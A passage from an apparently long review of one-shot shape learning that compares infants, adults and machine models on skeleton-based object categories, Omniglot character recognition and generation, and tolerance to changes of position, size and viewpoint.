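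The infants might have noticed only a rough difference in layout, such as two parts below a third instead of one on either side. In a second experiment, Ayzenberg and Lourenco kept the rough layout and moved one part halfway along the central segment. Again, 33 of 48 infants looked longer at the object with the different skeleton. On the first test trial after habituation, most infants also looked longer at an object with the old skeleton and a new surface form. They could therefore see that the surface had changed, but still treated the object as more familiar over the rest of the test.

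The researchers tested several computer models with a similar procedure. They fed each model's output into a small network that learned to reproduce it, and used that network's error as a stand-in for looking time. A model that computes the skeleton came closest to the infants. Four pretrained neural networks, including one trained on videos from cameras worn on infants' heads, did worse than the infants in the first experiment and no better than chance in the second. Most of these networks could classify the objects by surface form, so they could extract some information from the videos. A model of motion did about as well as the infants, so it is unclear how much the infants relied on movement.

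The first version of Ayzenberg and Lourenco's paper called their infant experiment one-shot categorisation, and the reviewers objected. In the published reviews, they compared the experiment to showing infants two light grey patches and a dark one. The infants would find the light patches more alike, but nobody would say they had learned a category. One reviewer also found that objects with the same skeleton tended to share more pixels. The researchers replied that the infants and the skeletal model had both done better than a model that compared pixels. They also argued that the infants had to remember the first object, because it never appeared together with the others.

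That reply shows that the infants retained something about the object's shape, but not that they had formed a category with a boundary. Ayzenberg and Lourenco changed the title and moved the question to the discussion, where they acknowledge that looking times make it hard to separate learning a category from noticing a similarity. The experiments do suggest that sensitivity to the skeleton, which would help a learner generalise from one example, develops before children have much language. They can't determine whether this sensitivity is innate or comes from the first months of looking at a few objects from many sides.

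### Networks and the perceived similarity of new shapes

The networks might have matched the infants poorly because the procedure was unusual. The 2021 work on ShapeComp offers a more direct comparison. Morgenstern and colleagues took 109 measurements of each of 25,712 animal silhouettes and found that 22 dimensions captured over 95% of the variation. They then generated unfamiliar outlines using a pair of networks, one that produced shapes and another trained to distinguish them from real animal silhouettes. Fourteen people rated the similarity of 250 pairs of these outlines.

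Distance in ShapeComp's 22 dimensions correlated at 0.91 with the average ratings, although the researchers had not fitted it to human judgements. Networks that recognise objects in photographs, including GoogLeNet and ResNet101, predicted the ratings much less well. A network that can name objects in photographs therefore doesn't necessarily measure the similarity between new outlines as people judge it.

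ShapeComp's success with similarity judgements is compatible with its need for separate weights in the one-shot experiment, because people can rate how alike two shapes are overall without deciding which feature defines a class. Fixed weights sometimes failed for similarity judgements too. In one set of shapes, people gave more weight than ShapeComp did to what looked like a tail, the kind of distinctive part that mattered so much in the drawings.

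The comparison with networks also depends on how the researchers measured a network's representation of a shape. They used the last layer, where each of the 1,000 values is a score for a category of photographs. An invented outline belongs to none of these categories, so the scores may leave out information about shape that earlier layers still contain.

A convolutional network can still learn a space of shapes close to the one that predicts human ratings. To make ShapeComp faster, the researchers trained new networks on 800,000 generated shapes to reproduce its 22 values. One of these networks took images of only 40 × 40 pixels as input. For 1,000 shapes it had not seen before, the distances between its outputs had a correlation of 0.91 with ShapeComp's distances. However, this network learned from 800,000 examples, and measurements chosen by people determined where each shape belonged in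 the space.

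## Recognising a handwritten character after one example

Letters have true categories, unlike invented outlines, so two drawings either show the same letter or they don't. A foreign alphabet also contains dozens of shapes that are new to most participants.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, compared how well people and machines recognise a handwritten character after one example. Their collection, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and scripts invented for television. Twenty online participants drew each character by copying a printed version with a mouse or trackpad, and the researchers recorded their movements as well as the finished pictures.

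They set aside 30 alphabets as background, from which machines could learn what characters are like in general, and took ten of the remaining 20 for the test. In each trial, a participant saw one drawing of a character and looked for the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, all drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Forty people did one trial per alphabet, so nobody saw a character twice. They got 18 of 400 answers wrong, or 4.5%. They answered quickly and earned nothing extra for being right, so they might have been able to do better.

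A method that measured the distance between the inked pixels of two drawings was wrong 38.8% of the time. The Hierarchical Deep model, a probabilistic neural network, was wrong 34.8% of the time, a convolutional network 13.5%, and Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which the researchers had designed for characters, 3.3%. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, a rate based on only 400 answers, with a standard error of about one percentage point. BPL was therefore about as accurate as people, but the result doesn't show that it was better.

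All of these learners had seen more than one character. The background set has 964 characters with 20 drawings each, or 19,280 pictures. The convolutional network trained on 18 drawings of each character, and the researchers used the other two to check its progress.

### Characters as programs for a pen

BPL represents a character as a short program for moving a pen. For example, the program might draw a vertical line and then a curve that starts halfway down it. Running the program several times gives slightly different drawings of the same character.

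To invent a character, BPL first picks the number of strokes, with probabilities based on how often each number occurs among characters in the background alphabets. It then splits each stroke into simple movements separated by brief pauses. These movements come from a library of 1,250, which the researchers made by grouping about 55,000 recorded pen movements. BPL chooses each movement based on the one before it, so right angles and repeated bumps appear about as often as they do in real scripts. Five control points and a size turn each movement into a smooth curve.

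Finally, BPL decides where each stroke begins. If S_i is stroke i and R_i is its relation to earlier strokes, the probability of the whole character ψ is

P(ψ) = P(κ) · Π_i P(S_i) · P(R_i | S_1, …, S_{i−1})

where the product runs over all κ strokes. The researchers estimated that 50% of strokes begin somewhere along an earlier stroke, 34% begin independently, 11% begin at the end of an earlier stroke and 5% at its start. BPL therefore favours a second stroke that branches off the first over one that begins at the same point, by a factor of ten before it considers the details.

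To produce one drawing of the character, BPL slightly changes the control points, the sizes and the places where strokes attach. It then shifts and rescales the result, lays ink along the path and adds blur and noise. The researchers estimated the usual size of these changes by comparing different people's drawings of the same background characters.

To recognise a character, BPL has to infer the strokes that produced the ink. It thins the lines to a width of one pixel and finds the points where they end or fork. A simulated pen then travels over the lines many times, usually taking the straightest path at a fork. This produces up to 150 possible ways of drawing the character, called parses. BPL keeps the most probable ones and adjusts them to fit the ink.

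For each of the 20 candidates, BPL keeps five parses ψ_1 to ψ_5 with weights w_1 to w_5. It then changes only the details θ that vary from one drawing to the next, so that each parse fits the test drawing T as well as possible. Leaving out an average over slight variants of each parse, the score of candidate c is

log P(T | c) ≈ log Σ_i w_i · max_θ [P(T | θ) · P(θ | ψ_i)]

P(T | θ) is high if the adjusted strokes reproduce the ink, and P(θ | ψ_i) is high if the adjustments are no larger than those common in handwriting. Bending an L into a V could reproduce the V's ink perfectly, but the score would still be low because people's Ls don't vary that much. In one published illustration, BPL learned a character from one drawing and scored three new drawings. The drawing of the same character scored −646, and the other two scored −1,276 and −1,794.

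BPL also does the comparison in reverse, by parsing the test drawing and fitting the result to the candidate. The reverse comparison would add nothing if the calculation were exact, but the search is approximate, and using both directions worked better in pilot tests.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers disabled them one at a time. When they set BPL to allow for three times the normal variation between drawings, its error rate rose from 3.3% to 11.0%. When they made it draw each character as a single long curve, the error rate rose to 14.0%. So besides strokes, the model needed an accurate estimate of how much handwriting varies, as Miller and colleagues had also found with the letter A.

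BPL had two advantages over the networks. Its designers built in the fact that characters consist of pen strokes, and it learned from recordings of people drawing, while the networks were trained only on finished pictures. The networks' higher error rates therefore can't be attributed to their learning method alone. These advantages don't make the comparison between BPL and people unfair, because the people in the experiment also knew how to write.

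### Training a network to compare

The convolutional network was trained to sort drawings into 964 known characters, a task that didn't closely resemble the test. For the test, the researchers used one of its inner layers to measure the similarity of new drawings. Koch, Zemel and Salakhutdinov instead trained a Siamese network, which processes two drawings with the same weights, to predict whether they show the same character. Its error rate on the test was 8.0% after training on the background set and distorted copies of its drawings.

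*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses a form of meta-learning in which every training step, called an episode, is a small one-shot test. In each episode, the network receives one example of each of several randomly chosen characters and has to classify further drawings of them. The characters change between episodes, so memorising them is little help. The network improves only by learning a representation in which drawings of the same character lie close together, whatever the character is.

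A simpler version comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Let f(x) be the network's representation of drawing x, and let S_k be the set of examples of character k. The prototype of that character is the average of its examples' representations:

c_k = (1/|S_k|) · Σ_{x in S_k} f(x)

A function called softmax then turns the distances d between a new drawing and the prototypes into probabilities:

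p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), c_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(f(x), c_j))

Snell and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance for d. Suppose the representation has only two numbers instead of the 64 in their network. The single example of character A lies at (1, 1) and the single example of B at (3, 2), so these points are the prototypes. A new drawing lies at (1.5, 1.5). Its squared distance from A is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and from B it is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. The probability that it shows A is therefore

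e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−2.5)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88

The training error is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct character. If the drawing shows A, the error is about 0.13 and the weights hardly change. If it shows B, the error is about 2.13, and backpropagation changes the weights so that this drawing and the example of B move closer together. When the network is later given a new alphabet, its weights stay fixed and it only has to compute where the new examples lie.

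The boundary between A and B is the straight line halfway between the two prototypes, which is 4u + 2v = 11 for a representation (u, v). A classifier this simple can work only if f already accounts for the complicated variation in handwriting, so almost all of a prototypical network's ability at one-shot recognition comes from the earlier training. With one example per character, the network differs from a matching network only in its choice of distance.

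That training uses a lot of pictures. Snell and colleagues put 60 characters in each episode, with one example of each character and five more drawings of it to classify, so each episode has 360 pictures. Even 10,000 episodes, a low number for meta-learning, would show the network 3.6 million pictures, though the same drawings appear many times.

### How the test became easier

Vinyals and colleagues also changed the test by drawing the candidates from all alphabets together and training on 1,200 characters instead of 964. They counted each character's rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as three new characters, which gave 4,800 classes. On this version, their matching network chose correctly among 20 candidates 93.8% of the time, while comparing raw pixels gave the right answer 26.7% of the time. The prototypical network reached 96.0%.

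The 4.0% error rate is not directly comparable with people's 4.5%, because the people took a harder test. For their 2019 progress report on Omniglot, Lake and colleagues therefore trained a prototypical network on the original background set and tested it within single alphabets. Its error rate was 13.7%, about the same as that of the simple convolutional network of 2015.

In their table of error rates, the first three columns of results are for candidates from one alphabet and the last is for candidates from mixed alphabets.

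| Learner | 30 background alphabets, 964 characters | 5 alphabets, 146 characters on average | 30 alphabets plus rotated copies, 3,856 classes | Mixed alphabets: 40 plus rotated copies, 4,800 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% (no background set) | | | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | | |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | | |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
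| Siamese network | | | 8.0%* | |
| Matching network | | | | 6.2% |
| MAML | | | | 4.2% |
| Graph network | | | | 2.6% |
| ARC | | | 1.5%* | 2.5%* |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | | | |
| Variational homoencoder | 18.7% | | | 4.8% |

\* With further distorted copies of the training drawings.

MAML, a form of meta-learning, searches for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. The graph network's representation of a drawing depends on the other drawings in the trial. ARC, the system in *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017), alternates between parts of two pictures. The recursive cortical network builds shapes out of parts. The variational homoencoder is a network that can also generate new drawings.

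Most of the prototypical network's improvement came before the researchers mixed the alphabets. Its error rate fell from 13.7% to 6.0% with the rotated copies, and then to 4.0% with mixed candidates and ten more background alphabets. Part of the first drop may have come from larger training episodes, which Snell and colleagues had found to help. The rotated copies made single alphabets large enough to use 60 characters per episode instead of 20.

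Lake and colleagues objected to the rotated copies because these multiply the number of background characters, which was already far larger than their estimate of how many most people know. They objected less to random stretching and shifting, which could stand in for invariances human vision already has. They promoted a version with only five alphabets, about 2,920 drawings, to bring the background closer to what they thought a person knows.

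The prototypical network's error more than doubled with this smaller background set, while BPL's rose by only 0.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that BPL needed much less training on characters because of its built-in assumptions.

### Networks that reached human accuracy

The progress report called BPL's strong assumptions "controversial but so far necessary" when background experience is limited. Two years later, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) described a network that beat BPL on the original test with much weaker assumptions. The network was trained on the 964 background characters without adding rotated or distorted copies. It chose correctly 97.5% of the time, equivalent to 10 errors in 400 trials, compared with 13 for BPL and 18 for people.

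Their network first uses convolutional layers to turn each of the two drawings into a 16-by-16 grid of local descriptions. A mechanism called attention then updates each description with information from other places in the same drawing, and then from the other drawing. The network does all this twice before it computes a probability that the two drawings show the same character. The designers gave it no information about strokes, but after training it matched corresponding strokes in the two drawings, even when people had drawn them quite differently.

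The paper also reports a perfect score, but it is less comparable to human accuracy. Each run of the test has 20 drawings to classify and 20 candidates, and every candidate is the right answer once. Polis and Ilin got the perfect score by using this fact to find the best one-to-one matching of drawings to candidates. If two drawings looked most like the same candidate, one had to be matched with a different candidate. The human participants couldn't do this, because each saw only one trial per alphabet.

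With five background alphabets, the network had an error rate of 21% without rotated copies, five times BPL's. With rotated copies, its error rate fell to 4.9%, close to the human figure. Rotated copies add no new handwriting, so the network achieved this with the same drawings as BPL and without the recordings of pen movements. However, Polis and Ilin decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on ten further alphabets, so the five alphabets weren't quite the only background data. Still, if rotated copies are allowed, BPL's assumptions about strokes no longer seem necessary for human-level accuracy from a few alphabets.

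Pen recordings do not always improve accuracy. When Polis and Ilin gave a version of their network the sequence of pen positions instead of pictures, accuracy on the original test fell from 97.5% to 85.5%. They suspected that this was because the version lacked convolutional layers, which help a network recognise a stroke wherever it appears. BPL benefited from the recordings because its design specified how to use them.

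Yu, Mineyev and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from One and Only One Shot*, used no background characters at all. Their method treats a drawing as if it were painted on a sheet of rubber, and asks how well one can make it match another drawing by deforming the sheet a little. For drawings M and M′, the distance is

D(M, M′) = min over α, a, b of ‖a · M′(α) + b − M‖², with V(α) ≤ ε

where α is a deformation of the sheet, a and b adjust the contrast, and ε is a small limit on the amount of distortion V(α).

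To calculate V, the method lays a grid over the sheet and compares how much neighbouring edges of the grid have stretched. If every edge doubles in length, the ratios are all 2 and V is zero, so enlarging a letter carries no penalty. If one edge doubles while its neighbour keeps its length, V is at least log 2 − log 1 ≈ 0.69. Shifting or rotating the whole sheet also leaves V at zero, so in principle a 6 could match a 9 perfectly. But the method searches for a deformation in small steps from the original position and may never reach the half-turn this match requires.

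This search often gets stuck when it has to move every pixel separately. Yu and colleagues begin with heavily blurred drawings and let only the four corners of the sheet move. They then reduce the blur and allow finer deformations, starting each stage from the previous solution.

The method gives a test drawing the label of the nearest candidate. On the original Omniglot test it made 27 errors out of 400 (6.75%), nine more than people made, though with samples this small some of the difference could be luck. On a standard set of handwritten digits, it reached 80% accuracy from the first training picture of each digit. Vinyals and colleagues' matching network, trained on Omniglot, had reached 72% on a one-shot test with digits. The two tests may have used different examples, so the comparison is rough, but a similarity measure that people designed did at least as well on digits as one learned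 from thousands of characters.

As with Geman and colleagues' elastic matching, the researchers supplied the assumption that smooth deformations matter less than other differences. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) proposes calling one-shot learning "true" only when the system starts without pretraining or sophisticated built-in knowledge. Its own system describes a character as a mixture of simple blobs of ink. This assumes less than a description in pen strokes does, but it is still an assumption, and by the 1992 argument every one-shot learner needs one.

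More recent work has mostly used Omniglot in other ways, so the 2021 result is still the most useful one to compare with people. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) uses the characters to study when a network relies on examples in its input and when it relies on its weights. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) pools all 50 alphabets and divides the characters at random, with 1,298 for training and 162 for testing, so letters from one alphabet can appear in both sets. The original test ruled this out. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) lists accuracies of 97.6% and 98.7% for two earlier systems with 20 candidates. It tests its own network with up to 60 candidates, more than the average of about 32 characters in an Omniglot alphabet.

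Machines have solved one-shot classification of characters by the original measure. This refutes the claim that neural networks can't recognise a new character from one example as accurately as people do. We learn much less from it about how people do it, because very different methods do well on the test. BPL fits pen strokes, Polis and Ilin's network matches regions of two pictures, and Yu and colleagues' method deforms a sheet, yet all three come within about two percentage points of human accuracy. To decide which of them resembles human learning, one would have to compare the mistakes that people and machines make, or see how their accuracy changes with unusual drawings. The test also doesn't measure whether a learner can tell when a character falls outside a category, because one of the 20 candidates is always right.

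### Drawing and inventing characters

Lake and colleagues wanted one system to do five tasks: classify characters, work out how someone had drawn a character, draw new examples of it, invent characters that fit an unfamiliar alphabet, and invent characters freely. They compared BPL with people in what they called visual Turing tests. Judges saw work by people next to work by BPL and had to say which came from the machine, so 50% correct would mean they couldn't tell.

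Each judge compared nine new examples of a character drawn by different people with nine drawn by BPL. The judges correctly identified BPL's drawings 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. When BPL expected too much variation between drawings, the judges were right 80% of the time. When they watched films of a character being drawn instead of seeing the finished drawings, they were right 59% of the time, rising to 71% if BPL chose the order and direction of its strokes at random.

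When people and BPL invented characters for an unfamiliar alphabet, about half the judges noticed some difference between the two kinds of drawing, although they disagreed about which looked human. Of the 35 judges, 8 were reliably above chance and 10 were reliably below it. A judge who is consistently wrong can tell the drawings apart but has mixed up which is which. These two groups offset each other, so the judges' average accuracy was 49%, close to chance. For freely invented characters, average accuracy was 51%, and only 2 of 25 judges did reliably better than chance.

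The researchers acknowledged that BPL captures less of the structure in characters than people do. It does not explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines, or the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional.

Networks made slower progress on these tasks. In 2019, Lake and colleagues found that networks sometimes drew convincing new examples, but also produced blurred strokes or varied a character too much or too little. *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (Boutin, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) was the first to compare such drawings with people's numerically. It scored how recognisable a network's drawings of a new character are and how much they differ from one another. Both scores are needed because a network can produce recognisable drawings by copying its example exactly, without generalising, and diverse ones by scribbling.

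The two main families of network tested had opposite weaknesses. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, varied their drawings too little. Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures into a few numbers and rebuild them, produced more varied but less recognisable characters. With suitable settings, some models came close to the human scores for both variety and recognisability.

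A follow-up, *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023), added diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. The diffusion models came closest to human drawings overall on Omniglot and on a set of quick sketches of objects. Their drawings were more recognisable than those of the other networks, and their diversity lay between the two. However, the scores are averages over many characters, so a network could match people's average diversity and still vary the wrong things, such as the number of strokes where a person would vary their slant. When people drew from a single invented outline, what they kept fixed was at least as informative as how much they changed.

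There is some evidence that built-in strokes still help models invent characters. *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020) compared ordinary networks with hybrids that build a character stroke by stroke and use networks to learn which strokes go together. The hybrid with the most explicit structure assigned the highest probability to characters it hadn't seen, and the characters it invented looked much like people's. The ordinary networks produced characters closer to their training examples. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) then used a single model of this kind for several of the Omniglot tasks, whereas most networks had been designed only for classification or only for drawing.

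## New shapes at another position, size or viewpoint

Someone who has seen a new shape once will seldom see it again at the same size, from the same angle and in the same part of the visual field. Online tolerance is the ability to recognise an object at a position, size or angle at which one has never seen it. Everyday recognition often doesn't require this ability. People have seen dogs at many distances and across their visual field, so they may recognise a new dog anywhere because of their experience with other dogs. Experimenters therefore need objects from unfamiliar categories to test online tolerance. If people have it after one view, they don't need the extra examples that a learner comparing raw pixels would need for every other position and size.

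### Korean letters at a glance

Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, tested people who had never learned Korean letters. Participants saw two letters, two seconds apart, and said whether they were the same. Each letter appeared for 33 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move towards it. Guessing would be right half the time.

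Vision scientists measure size in degrees of visual angle, and one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. When both letters appeared in the centre of the screen, ten participants averaged above 83% even if one letter was half a degree in size and the other five degrees. They did about as well when both letters were the same size. The differences weren't statistically significant, although with only ten participants a small drop in performance could have gone unnoticed.

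Changes of position mattered more. When the first letter appeared in the centre and the second seven degrees to the side, accuracy stayed high for two-degree letters. For half-degree letters, it fell significantly at a distance of only one degree. On a graph of letter size against distance from the centre, the region of accurate recognition is roughly V-shaped. People also did worse when the first letter was at the side and the second in the centre than the other way round.

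Han and colleagues explained this pattern with an eccentricity-dependent network (eccentricity is the distance from the point where someone is looking). The network receives ten crops of each picture, all with the same centre and each 1.5 times as wide as the one before. The smallest crop shows the centre in fine detail, and the largest, about 38 times as wide, shows the whole scene at low resolution. The same filters process every crop, and the last layer keeps each filter's strongest response across the ten crops.

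If a letter in the centre grows by a factor of 1.5, each crop contains what the next smaller crop contained before, so the strongest responses hardly change. A tenfold enlargement is log 10 / log 1.5 ≈ 5.7 such steps, which ten crops can cover. A letter that moves sideways drops out of the small crops and remains only in the large, coarse ones. Only large letters are legible at that resolution, which produces the V.

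The researchers trained this network and an ordinary CNN on handwritten digits of many sizes at many positions. With no further training, they compared the networks' representations of Korean letters and counted two letters as the same if the representations correlated strongly enough. The eccentricity-dependent network recognised resized letters well. The CNN, which could recognise digits at any size, did better than chance on resized letters but much worse than people. When letters changed position, the CNN did too well to match people, because its accuracy didn't fall with distance from the centre.

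Comparing two representations ordinarily gives the same result in either order, so it can't explain why people did worse when the first letter was at the side than when the second was. Han and colleagues therefore had their network store the first letter separately at each resolution, compare the second letter with each stored version, and use the best match. A letter first seen at the side leaves only coarse versions in memory, so accuracy falls, as it does in people.

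Some of this agreement comes from the researchers' choices. They tried several designs, reported the one closest to the human data, and set the threshold for "same" separately in each condition to maximise accuracy. The tolerance to size also follows almost directly from the network's design. The experiment therefore shows that a network built this way can behave like people. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, people could still have acquired the same tolerance through early experience.

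### Limited tolerance or poor eyesight

A letter shown to the side is in a new place, but it is also harder to see. In *A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs*, Blything, Biscione and Bowers (2020) argued that Han and colleagues had confused these two effects. A fair test keeps both letters equally far from the centre and compares trials where they appear on the same side with trials where they appear on opposite sides. In the original experiment, people did about equally well on both kinds of trial. For the largest letters, this means near-complete tolerance to a shift of 14 degrees.

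Han and colleagues had rejected poor eyesight as an explanation because three Korean participants recognised the letters well even at the side. Blything and colleagues replied that Koreans have had practice with blurred letters, since readers constantly see them on either side of the one they are looking at. The comparison of same and opposite sides is the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on what Koreans have practised.

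Blything and colleagues also showed that an ordinary CNN can produce the human pattern if its input gets noisier with distance from the centre. They pretrained VGG16, a standard CNN, on digits with this noise at many positions. The network then learned Korean letters at one position and recognised them nearly as well on the opposite side, and the noise impaired recognition of small letters most. Explaining the effects of position therefore doesn't require a special network design. The network still didn't reproduce the effect of order, which they suspect arises because a blurred, unfamiliar letter is hard to hold in memory for two seconds. Their commentary also doesn't explain why the CNN has trouble with changes of size.

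### Objects learned in one place

The same group's larger study, *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation tolerance* (Blything, Biscione and colleagues, 2020), had 70 participants. It used 24 pictures of invented three-dimensional objects, paired so that both objects had similar parts in different layouts. One object in each pair belonged to category A and the other to category B, so participants couldn't rely on a single part to tell the categories apart. Each object was five degrees wide. A camera followed participants' eyes, and a mask replaced the object if they looked more than 1.5 degrees away from a central cross.

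Seven groups of ten people learned the objects at different positions. In the table, "side" means nine degrees from the centre, and guessing would give 50%.

| Where participants learned the objects | Viewing time at test | Accuracy at a trained position | Accuracy at a new position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Unlimited | 98% | 94% after a 9° shift |
| Centre | 100 ms | 97% | 82% after 9° |
| Centre, with 100 ms views in training too | 100 ms | 93% | 80% after 9° |
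| Centre and one side | 100 ms | 93% at the side | 85% at the other side |
| Centre, then half the objects on each side | 100 ms | 83% at the side | 81% at the other side |
| One side | 100 ms | Not tested | 84% after 18° |
| Half the objects on each side | 100 ms | 97% | 89% after 18° |

The group that learned the objects in the centre and on one side was eight percentage points less accurate on the new side than on the learned one, although both sides are equally far from the centre. People therefore seem to recognise an object slightly less well in a new position even when they can see it equally well. Blything and colleagues call this tolerance rather than invariance, because invariance would mean no loss of accuracy.

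The participants learned each object at one or two positions, but they saw it many times. They first heard its category while looking at it, then practised with feedback, and usually had to classify all 24 objects correctly in a row before the test. The researchers excluded another 17 people who didn't finish training within 90 minutes. So the experiment measures how well people recognise well-learned objects at new positions. Han and colleagues' participants saw the first letter only once before each judgement, but they had to remember it for only two seconds. Together, the two experiments make it likely that tolerance to position doesn't depend on practising the object in many places, but neither measured long-term memory after a single exposure.

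### Why a convolutional network can fail after a shift

Blything and colleagues trained VGG16 on the same 24 objects at one position until it classified all of them correctly, then moved the objects by up to four times their width. Without pretraining, the network recognised the objects only near where it had learned them. With pretraining on ImageNet, its accuracy fell only from about 100% to about 85% at the largest shifts, a drop much like people's.

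A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, but when an object moves, the filters' responses move with it, and the final layers of VGG16 have separate weights for each place in the resulting map. Training with the object only on the left does not adjust the weights for the right-hand side. Global average pooling removes this problem by replacing each filter's map with its average, which stays the same when the responses move around the map. With this layer, VGG16 recognised the objects perfectly at every position without pretraining. That is useful in a machine, but the pretrained network matches people better, because their accuracy drops a little at new positions.

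Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn to Be*, tested whether seven CNNs could recognise objects at new positions. Without pretraining, only DenseNet-121 did so consistently for most kinds of object. ResNet-50 failed even though it has global average pooling, possibly because its layers skip some positions as they process a picture, so a shift can alter the responses as well as move them. Pretraining on ImageNet helped every network. VGG16, for example, learned handwritten letters at one position and then recognised 84% of them across the whole picture, compared with 5% without pretraining and 3.8% for guessing.

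Much simpler training can be enough, provided the network sees the same objects in different places. After VGG16 had seen letters all over the picture, it learned digits at one position and recognised 97% of them elsewhere. In another experiment, the picture was divided into nine areas, and the network saw two letters in each. Letters appeared in every part of the picture, but each stayed in its own area, and the network didn't learn to recognise letters or digits at other positions. These results agree with Anselmi and colleagues' proposal that a learner becomes tolerant by watching other objects move.

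Networks can also lose this tolerance. After training on objects in all positions, some networks became worse at recognising those same objects elsewhere once they had trained further with the objects in one position. To measure tolerance without retraining, Biscione and Bowers compared the representations directly. If T is the average similarity between representations of one object at two positions, and U the average similarity between different objects, their measure is

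I = (T − U) / (1 − U)

Subtracting U matters because a network that gives every picture the same representation would have a high T without recognising anything. If T is 0.9 and U is 0.4, I is 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. This is also the average for kinds of object the networks had never seen, after training on other objects in all positions. Before that training, the value of I was almost always below 0.2, and retraining at one position lowered it again. So a network that fails after learning a new object in one place may have had the necessary tolerance until retraining overwrote it. A method that leaves the weights unchanged would avoid this problem.

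### Size, rotation and the number of other objects

In a second paper, *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (Biscione and Bowers, 2021), the same researchers extended the test to changes in size, rotation in the picture plane, brightness, contrast and viewpoint. They trained CNNs on ten categories of computer-generated objects, such as benches and clocks, and tested them on ten others, such as guitars and sofas. In each trial the network had to pick a transformed object from five candidates by comparing representations, so chance accuracy was 20%.

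The networks were right about 90% of the time for every change except viewpoint, where accuracy was about 70%. On photographs of real objects, accuracy for viewpoint fell to about 60%. Training with only five objects from each category, 50 in all, worked as well as training with hundreds, although the networks saw each object in many transformed versions. Learning to handle one kind of change didn't help with another, except between brightness and contrast. For example, a network that had learned to handle rotation was no better with changes of size.

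The result for size conflicts with Han and colleagues' claim that CNNs hardly transfer such tolerance beyond the kind of picture they trained on. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, because the two teams used different networks, objects and scoring methods. But the later experiments show that a standard CNN can learn tolerance to size from some objects and apply it to others, so Han and colleagues' result can't reflect a general limit of such networks.

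In one version of the experiment, the network learned to classify pairs of pictures as showing the same object or different objects, without using category names. On new categories it was right about 95% of the time after changes of position or size and 83% after changes of viewpoint, compared with 50% for guessing. Infants might learn in a similar way, because an object that moves or turns in front of them usually remains the same object. In the experiment, however, the researchers labelled the matching pairs for the network.

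### Turning an object in depth

Changes of position and size affect the whole picture in a regular way. When an object turns in depth, some surfaces disappear and others come into view, and a single picture contains no direct information about the hidden side. Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s about how well people recognise objects after such a turn.

Bülthoff and Edelman reported in 1992 that people who had learned objects resembling bent pieces of wire recognised them poorly from new angles. They concluded that people store two-dimensional views and interpolate between them. In one version of this theory, the match between a new view x and a known object is

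m(x) = Σ_i c_i · exp(−‖x − v_i‖² / 2σ²)

where the v_i are the stored views, the c_i are weights, and σ determines how quickly the match weakens as views become less similar. A view halfway between two stored views gets support from both. After one view there is only one term, which shrinks as the object turns, so the theory predicts little tolerance. In *How are Three-Dimensional Objects Represented in the Brain?* (2004), a summary of experiments from this side of the dispute, recognition was consistently better at familiar viewpoints, and depth information from the two eyes helped only partly.

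Biederman, whose theory describes objects as simple volumes in certain relations, objected that bent wires are unusual because they all consist of the same kind of part and differ only in measurements such as angles and lengths. These measurements change in the picture as the object turns. For example, a rod lying across the line of sight looks about half as long after one end turns 57 degrees towards the viewer. Other properties, such as whether an edge is straight or curved, look the same from most viewpoints. In 1993, Biederman and Gerhardstein added a distinctive part to each of ten wire objects, and people then recognised them almost equally fast at any angle tested. Critics replied that participants knew which object they were looking for and could search for the extra part.

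Biederman and Bar made this strategy harder in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects* (1999). Participants received no training and no hint about how the objects might differ. They saw an invented two-part object for 400 milliseconds, then a mask, then a second object at another position for 300 milliseconds, and said whether the objects were the same. When the objects differed, the difference was either in a measurement, such as a part's length relative to its width, or in a property that rotation does not change, such as whether a part was straight or curved. The researchers chose the differences so that people detected both kinds equally often when both objects were shown from the same viewpoint.

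Biederman and Bar then rotated the second object by 57 degrees on average. According to their later reply to critics, *Differing views on views* (Biederman and Bar, 2000), this raised the error rate by 3.3% when the objects differed in the kind of part and by 46.2% when they differed in measurement. People did well below chance on the differences in measurement, so they must usually have answered "same", presumably because they mistook a real difference in shape for an effect of the rotation.

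The result is good evidence that one view can be enough when objects differ in the right way, but two features of the design probably helped. The researchers chose angles from which the same parts were still identifiable. They also used only 12 basic objects in 192 trials, so participants soon became familiar with the objects despite having no advance training.

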